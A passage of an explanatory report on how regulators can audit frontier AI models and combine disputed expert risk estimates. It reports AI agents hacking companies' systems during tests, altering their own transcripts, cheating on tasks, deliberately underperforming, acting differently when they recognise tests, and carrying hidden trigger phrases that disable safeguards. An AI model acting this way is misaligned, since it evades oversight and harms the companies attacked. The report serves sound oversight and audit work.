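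A developer can miss some of its own records even when it is searching them for incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 test sessions and announced that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the company later discovered it had overlooked a set of sessions, and found a fourth case among them.

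Next, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests with the same settings, which can expose invented or hand-picked results. The auditor then runs new tests that the developer has not seen. Some of these should use Model M with its safeguards switched off, to show how much damage the model could do if the safeguards failed.

Interviews come after the tests, when the auditor knows what to ask. Staff can explain who approved a release and whether anyone objected, but they are less reliable about how much a model can do. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model in 2026 estimated that they were about 12 times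 as productive as they would be unaided. METR took such answers into account but found them hard to interpret.

Finally, the auditor states what it was not allowed to see. METR now states at the top of some reports whether the developer removed anything important to the conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between company and public interests, and whether the missing text mattered to the conclusions. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Model M's auditor might write: "The developer did not let us see customer complaints, so we give no opinion on how the safeguards perform in use."

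### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can report that they "found no serious problems" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. The table applies them to Model M.

| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; queries to several versions of the model, plus a few internal documents | "In three weeks of testing we found no sign that Model M reliably helps with new kinds of attack" | Abilities that take skill to bring out, practices that differ from the documents, any deliberate concealment |
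| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across the company, the power to remove safeguards | "We reproduced the developer's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release rules" | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of continuous monitoring; the weights of every model and the right to examine any decision | "The developer has carried out no large training run that it did not disclose" | Tampering with the monitoring system, collusion between several parties |
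| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams; unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware | "The developer kept to the agreed computing limit, even if it was trying to cheat" | Entirely new methods of evasion, chips compromised before delivery |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the developer. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the developer's statements at face value. An AAL-2 auditor relies on direct evidence but still assumes that nobody is actively hiding things. An AAL-4 auditor does not make that assumption and borrows methods from arms control, since the United States and China might one day need to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

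Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 would become achievable by the middle of the year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

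These levels describe how thoroughly an auditor can rule out mistakes and deception by the developer, not how safe the model is.

### Why a repeated result can still mislead

Repeating a test with the same questions, tools and scoring rules reproduces its faults as well as its result. Four faults matter most for safety claims, and the first is that testers put in too little effort. A criminal may spend months learning how to get the most out of Model M, while a tester has two weeks. In late 2025 the research group Epoch AI reported that GPT-5's score on a coding benchmark could differ by up to 11 percentage points depending on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. If the developer and the auditor both use a poor scaffold, they will agree on a score that is too low.

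A model may also deliberately underperform on tests. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the result as reassuring on that point, although the review also found many instances of the model cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions gave METR further confidence that the results were not misleading. An auditor can use such answers but has to trust the developer, and reviewing a model's reasoning only works as long as the reasoning is legible and honest.

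A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Recognising a test does not prove that a model changes its behaviour, but it means an auditor can't rule that out by assuming the model is unable to tell. An auditor can build tests from real requests, with personal details removed, and compare the model's answers with those it gives customers. Similar behaviour in both settings would be better evidence than a larger number of obvious tests.

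Leaked test questions are a more familiar problem. In 2025, Shanchao Liang and colleagues gave models short descriptions of software bugs, without the code, and asked which file contained the fault. The best result was 76% correct on a widely used public benchmark and 53% on projects from outside it. The most likely explanation is that the models had seen the benchmark in training and partly memorised it.

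Leaked test questions can bias a safety claim in either direction. If hacking exercises leak into Model M's training, the model will look more dangerous than it is. If the 1,000 forbidden requests leak into its safety training, the model may learn to refuse those particular requests, which would make its safeguards look better than they are. Repeating the leaked questions would reproduce the error in both cases, so the auditor needs fresh questions and a way to run them that the developer cannot observe.

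Test tasks may also differ from real ones. In 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the automatic checks on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was good enough to use without changes. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* quotes METR's conclusion that automatic scoring "may overestimate AI agent real-world performance". Scores can be wrong because the model found a shortcut. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that when METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it rejected at least 16% of the scored successes as illegitimate.

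An inflated hacking score overstates the danger, which is the safer kind of error. A safeguard test that uses simple one-line requests understates it, because those requests are easier to block than the disguised ones a patient, capable criminal would send.

### Zero failures in 300 trials

Suppose Model M's developer improves the safeguards after the first audit. The auditor sends 300 new requests for help with break-ins, and the model gives usable help with none of them. A model that fails occasionally could produce the same result by luck, so the test doesn't show that the failure rate is zero.

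Let *p* be the true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is (1 − *p*)^300. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the auditor sets that chance at 5% and solves for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the safeguards fail on less than about 1% of requests like these. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

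An upper bound of 1% is weak assurance for a product with millions of users. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, 300 trials would still produce no failures about 74% of the time, yet criminals who sent a million requests would get usable help about 1,000 times. The auditor would need roughly 300,000 trials without a failure to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 100,000.

The calculation also assumes that each trial adds new information. If the auditor made the 300 requests by rewording 30 originals, they may provide little more information than 30 trials, which would raise the upper bound to nearly 10%. If graders overlook half of the failures, the upper bound would double.

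For deliberate failures, adding trials may not help. If Model M behaves well whenever it recognises a test, it could pass 300,000 recognisable tests and fail the first real request. The same is true if someone has trained it to drop its safeguards when a message contains a secret phrase, because a random sample of requests will almost certainly not include the phrase. Random samples also don't reflect how criminals behave, since they look for a weakness and then use it repeatedly. An auditor worried about such failures has to search for them by inspecting the training data, reading the model's reasoning or paying skilled attackers to get past the safeguards.

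The same arithmetic limits what an auditor can learn from a sample of records. If the auditor rereads 60 of the 990 transcripts that the testers marked as blocked and finds no mistakes, there could still be about 47 mistakes among the 990, nearly five times the ten failures the developer reported. Rereading all 990 would be tedious but would add little to the audit's cost.

### Six days at OpenAI

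In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) announced that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping to validate its account of the intrusion, and that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour. The METR investigation had two people from METR and one from Redwood. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they worked and what they could not check.

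They agreed seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they had worked together or concealed anything. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation, its planned fixes, and how training had produced the behaviour.

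The investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the main model involved, to which OpenAI had restricted access after the incident.

The investigators tested whether their records were complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search may have missed relevant activity that didn't match its terms. After the investigators pointed out the gaps in a draft, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators then drew 100 random messages from a separate record of messages between the agents and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded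 that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

Any auditor could use this method if there are two records of the same events and the developer did not make one from the other. The investigators also had to consider whether the agents had altered the records. They found small, obvious alterations in about 7% of the transcripts and could not rule out better-hidden ones.

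Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do much of the reading. It produced over a thousand pages of analysis, which they could only spot-check. It once left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and they did not notice for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident, and the investigators acknowledged that they might not have detected dishonest analysis. A regulator should require such work to use at least one additional model from a different developer, and should require people to read a sample of the material in full.

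Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They also found that the test had contributed. Its makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, which encouraged the models to look for other ways. The impossible tasks also mean that a perfect hacker who followed the rules would score only 60% to 70%, which someone unaware of them could mistake for limited ability.

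OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day as the outside one (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and confirming its claims was outside their remit, so neither report was a check on the other. The visible differences between the investigators and OpenAI were about data and publication. The investigators wanted a fuller set of transcripts and got it. Their private report contained over 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version.

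METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues admitted that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their conclusions. A body with a legal right to enter would not have to consider whether its report might discourage future invitations.

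The investigation gave good evidence about which models were involved, but none about whether OpenAI's repairs would prevent another incident, which is what a regulator would most need to know. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be allowed to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Anthropic's agreement with METR over its own hacking incidents is broader in some respects. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information.

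### Seven weeks on an Anthropic risk report

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had a different design because METR was examining a written argument about the danger of automated research. Criticism of the staff survey was only part of the review.

A small METR team began work on 6 March with a confidential supplement to the report, which included the survey questions and an internal review. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and the finished review on 27 April, then published it on 8 May. The review rated the main claims separately for the information provided, the quality of the reasoning, and whether METR agreed.

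This showed where the argument was weak. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but it marked itself "uncertain" about whether the first point was enough to establish the second. A model that did all the engineering and ran all the experiments, with people only choosing the direction, could speed up AI development enormously without fully automating it. METR also wanted an argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research.

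METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and a "very unlikely" option (a chance below 1%). It expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey answers, so it wrote a second version of its review reflecting that correction.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it or redact anything. Even an unused veto can distort what the public learns, because reviewers know it is there. Anthropic had reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly, from the start, that a review was under way. If the review had never appeared, people would at least have known to ask why. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive details.

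The objection about partial automation soon mattered in practice. METR based its November assessment of the speed-up inside Anthropic on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and some 15 interviews. It attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI, mainly to models assisting human researchers. METR had also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

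Readers cannot fully check that verdict. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

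That is a fair reason for keeping the details from the public, but not from a regulator that can keep them confidential. Officials with the full report could have a second team test METR's reasoning. They should expect some disagreement, since METR's own researchers did not entirely agree.

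## Combining the judgements of experts who disagree

Suppose three security experts read the full audit of Model M. One puts the chance of a $1 billion attack within a year at 0.1%, another at 1% and the third at 10%. All three are competent, and they differ mainly because they have little data on rare events. The regulator can decide which of them to trust, map the range of views that a competent person could defend, or combine the three numbers with a formula.

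### Five signs of expertise

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably trust one expert over a rival without first becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and past success. A regulator can use all five better than most laypeople because it can hire technical staff, make experts answer each other, and keep records for years.

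A layperson who cannot judge an expert's premises may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence of greater expertise. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs of expertise, because practised debaters and coached witnesses have both. A regulator can remove most of the polish by having experts reply in writing over several weeks. But comparing answers this way works badly for rare events, where each side can usually find some answer to every objection.

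Agreement among experts is persuasive only if they reached it separately. Suppose a good reviewer would clear a safe model 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. One clearance triples the odds that Model M is safe. A second reviewer who runs separate tests and also clears it triples them again, to nine times the original odds. If the second reviewer just read the first one's report and agreed, the odds stay at three times the original. Goldman derives the general rule from Bayes' theorem. When expert X already believes a claim, the value of Y's agreement depends on this ratio:

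P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is false)

If expert Y is as likely to agree with expert X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's judgement adds nothing to X's. This is true even if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time. A few reliable experts who work separately can therefore outweigh a much larger group.

Credentials also reflect agreement, because the people who award them confirm that the holder has learned what they accept. They are of limited use in AI safety because the field has no long-established licence. A regulator might do better to look for relevant experience, such as years spent investigating real intrusions.

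Evidence of bias is often easy to find. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, because a layperson then has no unbiased expert to compare the others with. Many people who know frontier models well have worked for a developer, security firms sell protection against attacks, and some researchers raise money by warning of danger.

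Goldman thinks past success may be the best sign of expertise. Few people in 2001 could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Laypeople can therefore recognise an expert whose predictions keep coming true, even if they don't know how the expert makes them. But nobody has a record of predicting $1 billion attacks with AI models.

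### How the US nuclear regulator handles disputed earthquakes

Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with large earthquakes, which are too rare near most reactors for anyone to measure their frequency directly. In the 1980s two major studies of the central and eastern United States relied on expert judgement and produced significantly different results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an industry research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The committee's 1997 guidelines set out a procedure for such studies, and the NRC revised that procedure in 2018 in its *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*.

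The procedure does not ask experts to agree. It aims to capture what the NRC calls "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the best estimate, the spread of belief around it, and the outer limits of what the evidence allows. The people involved have separate roles:

- Resource experts present data, including its gaps and weaknesses, without arguing for any model.
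- Proponents argue for a particular model and answer challenges to it.
- Evaluators weigh all the data and models impartially, including any they developed themselves.
- Integrators, who are normally the same people as the evaluators, build a combined model and take responsibility for it.
- Peer reviewers check that the team followed the procedure and justified its choices. They do not have to agree with the result.

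A scientist may change roles if everyone knows about it. An evaluator can spend an hour defending her own theory as a proponent and then go back to judging it. The NRC has found this useful, and some scientists have ended up recommending against their own models.

Studies are done at one of four levels. At Level 1 a small team works mainly from existing information, and at Level 2 it also contacts proponents. Level 3 adds three formal workshops. The team reviews the data at the first, hears proponents debate at the second, and defends its draft model to the peer reviewers at the third. Level 4 replaces the team with a panel of experts or groups, who each make their own assessment with a facilitator's help. Cost and effort rise most between Levels 2 and 3, and the NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 about equally reliable.

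The result is usually a logic tree with a weighted branch for each defensible answer to a disputed question. For Model M, a team might give 70% weight to the view that the safeguards stop most skilled criminals, which implies a yearly risk of 0.2%, and 30% to the view that they do not, which implies 3%. The weighted average is about 1%, but the regulator would also see both branches and the reasons for the weights. The team must leave out views it considers indefensible and explain why, rather than give them a tiny weight to look inclusive.

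The NRC also tries to stop early figures from influencing the experts. It suggests that analysts show preliminary results as ratios to a base case, which hides the actual hazard, so that nobody adjusts the model to match an expected answer. A panel on Model M could likewise make its estimate without first seeing the developer's.

According to the NRC, no numerical test can show that a team has captured the full range of defensible views. The assurance comes from following the procedure and from the peer reviewers' approval. This is a weakness, because even a careful team and its reviewers can overlook the same defensible view.

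### The dispute over Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which owns the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on the California coast, completed a Level 3 study of the area's earthquake sources in 2015. In 2018 the company estimated that earthquakes would damage a reactor core there about once in 33,000 years (3 in 100,000 a year).

According to the NRC, Peter Bird, an emeritus professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks the figure should be 1.4 in 1,000, or about once in 715 years. That is 47 times higher. In *Correcting 4 False Assumptions in PG&E's Seismic Source Characterization*, Bird (2024) objected that the company had treated the nearby Irish Hills as a rigid block, allowed active thrust faults to slope at any angle, ignored geological structures more than about 330,000 years old, and dismissed satellite measurements of ground movement as not useful for a single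 site.

In March 2024 three campaign groups that Bird was advising petitioned the NRC. PG&E had meanwhile updated its work with a Level 1 study, and its *Diablo Canyon Updated Seismic Assessment* (2024) includes a chapter on the arguments that one of the groups, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, had made in public testimony. The NRC issued its decision in June 2025. A month later the groups wrote to the commissioners to protest that the NRC had failed to deal with Bird's case.

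The procedure made PG&E's assumptions clear enough for Bird to name the four he rejected. But although it was designed to capture the range of defensible views, Bird, a qualified critic, still reached an estimate that differed from the official one by a factor of 47. Both sides also have an interest in the result, since PG&E owns the plant and Bird was working for its opponents.

The method can also show where the uncertainty lies. In a trial at two sites, NRC's *Documentation Report for SSHAC Level 2* found that uncertainty about how the local ground responds to shaking was at least as large as uncertainty about the earthquakes or about how shaking travels. A similar study of Model M might find that experts disagree more about how many criminals would use it than about the model itself.

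A full Level 3 study usually takes years, and developers replace their leading models within months. A regulator could therefore use a Level 3 study for questions that outlast any single model, such as how attackers choose targets and what large attacks cost, and do a quick Level 1 update for each new release.

### Scoring experts with the classical model

The SSHAC procedure leaves the weights to the team's judgement. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who taught at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that calculates the weights from experts' performance. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it the best known method of its kind.

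Experts first answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. An expert asked how many days companies typically took to discover an intrusion last year might answer 4, 12 and 60.

The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into the bands in the proportions *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The organisers record the actual proportions, *s*, over *N* questions and measure how far they are from *p* with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

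KL(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

The expert's calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2*N* · KL(*s*, *p*). This is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 10 questions. One true value falls below Anna's range, four fall in each of the middle bands, and one falls above, so *s* = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1). Her divergence is about 0.044. Multiplying it by 20 gives 0.89, and her calibration score is about 0.83. Ben's ranges are too narrow, with three true values below them and three above, so *s* = (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3). His divergence is about 0.75. Multiplying it by 20 gives 15, and his calibration score is about 0.002.

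Scoring calibration alone would reward experts who give very wide ranges, so the model also scores information. For each question, the organisers set a plausible range wide enough to include every expert's answers, then calculate the share *r*ᵢ of that range covered by each of an expert's four bands. The information score for a question is Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ), which the organisers average over all the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, Anna might typically answer 25, 50 and 75, for a score of about 0.37, while Ben might answer 45, 50 and 55, for a score of about 1.76.

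An expert's score combines statistical accuracy, or calibration, with information (Cooke, 2016, *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*). The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two, and is zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. Calibration normally dominates because it can vary by several orders of magnitude, while information changes slowly. Without a cut-off, Anna's weight would be 0.83 × 0.37 ≈ 0.31 and Ben's about 0.003, so she would count roughly 100 times as much even though he is far more precise. With a cut-off of 0.05, Ben's weight would be zero.

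Ten questions are enough to show that Ben is poorly calibrated, but not to rank good experts. Even a perfectly calibrated expert has about a 5% chance of scoring below 0.05, and the difference between scores of 0.8 and 0.4 may be mostly luck.

### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

The method has been tested more than most ways of combining expert opinion. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) counted 49 studies since 2006, in which 516 experts made 6,508 assessments on test questions.

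Critics doubt that the scores predict performance on other questions. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen pointed out that a weighting method will look good when tested on the same questions that set the weights. When he left out one question at a time and used it as the test, the advantage of score-based weights over equal weights was much less clear. Cooke replied that this procedure was biased against score-based weights, because leaving out a question on which an expert did badly raises that expert's weight when that question is the test.

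Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, split the test questions from 33 studies into one set for calculating the experts' weights and another for checking them. On the first set, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of the 33 studies. On the second set, performance weighting was less statistically accurate than equal weighting, reaching 75% of the equal-weight value when 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, but its answers were about twice as informative.

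Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe objected more generally in 2015 that unequal weights were unlikely to bring significant benefits, because a valid measure of expertise is so hard to construct. That seems too pessimistic for fields with plenty of good test questions, but it is a strong objection for AI. A regulator should calculate the answer with both performance weights and equal weights. If the results are similar, the choice of method hardly matters. If they differ, the regulator should find out which experts account for the difference, and should be wary of the narrower answer if underestimating the danger would be worse than overestimating it.

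### Pooling 0.1%, 1% and 10%

If the regulator has no scores for the three experts on Model M, it can give them equal weight, but the answer will still depend heavily on how it averages their estimates. The plain average is (0.1 + 1 + 10) / 3 = 3.7%. The regulator could instead convert each probability into odds, take the geometric mean, and convert back. The odds are about 0.0010, 0.0101 and 0.1111. The cube root of their product is 0.0104, which is a probability of 1.03%.

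The plain average is defensible if the regulator thinks that one of the three experts is right about how the world works but doesn't know which. It then has a one in three chance of facing each level of risk, which gives an overall risk of 3.7%. The average suits disagreements about mechanism, such as whether attackers can evade the safeguards by splitting up their requests. It also suits calculations of expected loss, since a one in three chance of a 10% risk is serious whatever the other experts believe.

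The geometric mean of odds is defensible if the experts are all estimating the same thing from similar evidence and each is off by a random factor, too high as often as too low. Another advantage is that when the experts agree on how much new evidence changes the odds, they can update before or after pooling and get the same result. For example, if they agree that a newly discovered flaw doubles the odds of an attack, this method gives about 2.0% either way, while the plain average gives 6.8% if they update first and 7.1% if they pool first.

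The two methods are also sensitive to different kinds of extreme opinion.

| The three estimates | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1.03% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 0.10% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 17% | 2.1% |

One expert who puts the risk at one in a million barely affects the plain average but can cut the geometric mean tenfold. One who gives a very high estimate raises the plain average far more than the geometric mean. A developer would prefer the geometric mean if the panel included one very confident optimist, and a campaigner would prefer the plain average if it included one pessimist. The regulator should therefore choose the method before it sees any estimates.

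Neither method works if the experts hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose everyone starts with a risk estimate of 0.1%. Two investigators then find unrelated weaknesses in Model M, each of which raises the odds tenfold, and each investigator reports about 1%. Any average is also about 1%, but somebody who knew about both weaknesses would put the risk at about 9%. The experts should therefore share their evidence before they give final estimates. They should write down their first estimates separately, before sharing, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person.

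### Experts' forecasts about AI

Researchers have begun to collect estimates of specific AI risks. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters about epidemics of human origin that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of one at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts did not expect models to do this until after 2030. Further testing showed that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025. A pilot that Malcolm Murray and colleagues ran the same year is closer to the Model M question. They showed experts how models performed on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and asked them to estimate probabilities in an attack scenario.

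The biosecurity experts' mistake about timing was typical. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

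Todd also scored his own forecasts. In 2025 he joined LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI progress, and predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% a year before then. Both forecasts were higher than most of the panel's.

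Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. Model M's assessors have to predict the same ability.

A regulator should not conclude that experts have underestimated the harm by a similar amount. According to Todd, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. The record is about what models can do, but an attack also depends on criminals, defenders and luck. It would be better to assess models' abilities separately from these other factors. Security experts could estimate the damage criminals would do with a model of a given ability, and the regulator could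 estimate that ability from current tests or by extending recent trends, instead of relying on the same experts' guesses.

The regulator could also add AI forecasters to the panel. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and that AIs also came second and fifth. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that a team of 10 professional forecasters beat a team of the 10 best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been about 20 points.

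Using more systems did not produce better forecasts. A team of all 274 scored about 12 points per question worse than the professionals, probably because many of the systems were weak. Several AI forecasters may also run on the same model and read the same news, so their agreement could add little evidence under Goldman's rule. A regulator should not judge Model M's risk with a system built on Model M or any other model from the same developer.

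### Test questions for an event that has never happened

The classical model needs test questions that resemble the real one, but nobody can write a question with a known answer about a $1 billion attack that used a frontier model. The regulator can instead ask experts to estimate related quantities, such as the losses from past attacks before they see the insurers' figures, the number of serious intrusions that agencies will report next quarter, or how many of 1,000 new requests will get past Model M's safeguards.

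Such questions can show that someone is habitually overconfident, but not whether someone who predicts ordinary intrusions well can also predict extraordinary ones. The difficulty is worst for small probabilities. Suppose one expert gives each of 100 unrelated events a 0.1% chance and another gives each a 1% chance. If none of them happens, the first expert looks better, but there was a 37% chance of that result even if the second expert was right.

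Experts could also estimate how often less severe events will happen, such as attacks that cost $10 million or intrusions that defenders stop just in time. These events are common enough that the estimates can be scored within a year or two. Extrapolating to more severe events still requires an assumption about how frequency falls as damage rises. The experts should state that assumption openly, because a small change in it can greatly alter the final figure.

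### Shared sources and the choice of panel

Most outside experts on Model M will have read the same system card, and few will have tested the model themselves. If their errors are correlated, a large panel may be little more informative than a small one. A panel of *n* experts whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is about as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent experts. The 16 staff in Anthropic's February survey worked for the same company and used the same tools, so their errors may have been correlated. If the average correlation was 0.5, their answers were about as informative as those of two independent experts.

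A regulator can ask every panel member to list the evidence behind their estimate and say which parts they checked themselves. It can also give some members the raw test records without the developer's summary. If those members reach the same estimate as the members who read the summary, the agreement is much stronger evidence than if everyone had read it.

The choice of panel can matter more than the choice of pooling method. Suppose nine qualified experts are available, of whom three would say 0.1%, three 1% and three 10%. Whoever picks a panel of three can get a result as low as 0.1% or as high as 10%, whereas switching between the two pooling methods only moved the original panel's answer from 1.03% to 3.7%. If the panel were drawn at random, the chance of getting all three experts who would say 0.1% would be only 1 in 84.

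Interested parties often choose the experts. Anthropic chose the staff it surveyed about automated research. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, chose the reviewers who gave no company better than a D+. Both groups may have answered honestly, but the direction of each result is unsurprising. In SSHAC studies, the organisation that pays for the study also appoints the project manager, who helps select the technical leaders and peer reviewers. The NRC recommends that participants disclose conflicts of interest but does not automatically exclude those who have them. It also advises against letting one organisation dominate the team.

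For Model M, the developer, its critics and independent professional bodies could each nominate panel members. The regulator could remove nominees without relevant experience, then draw equal numbers at random from each list. Most of the people who know the model well have an interest in the outcome, so rather than being excluded, they could serve as proponents and answer questions while others make the estimates.

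The regulator should publish every estimate, without names if necessary, and show how the result changes when it leaves out each expert in turn. For the three experts on Model M, the plain average is 3.7%, but it falls to 0.55% without the most worried expert and rises to 5.5% without the least worried one. The average alone would not show readers how much it depends on one person.

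## Deciding on disputed evidence and defending the decision in court

Pooling the three experts' estimates for Model M gives 3.7% or 1.03% a year, depending on the formula. The regulator still has to approve or refuse the model, and neither number is enough to decide that. It also needs a rule about who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, a limit on the risk people should bear, and an idea of how bad each kind of mistake would be. If somebody sues, a judge will want to see how the regulator got from the evidence to the decision.

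### Who must prove what

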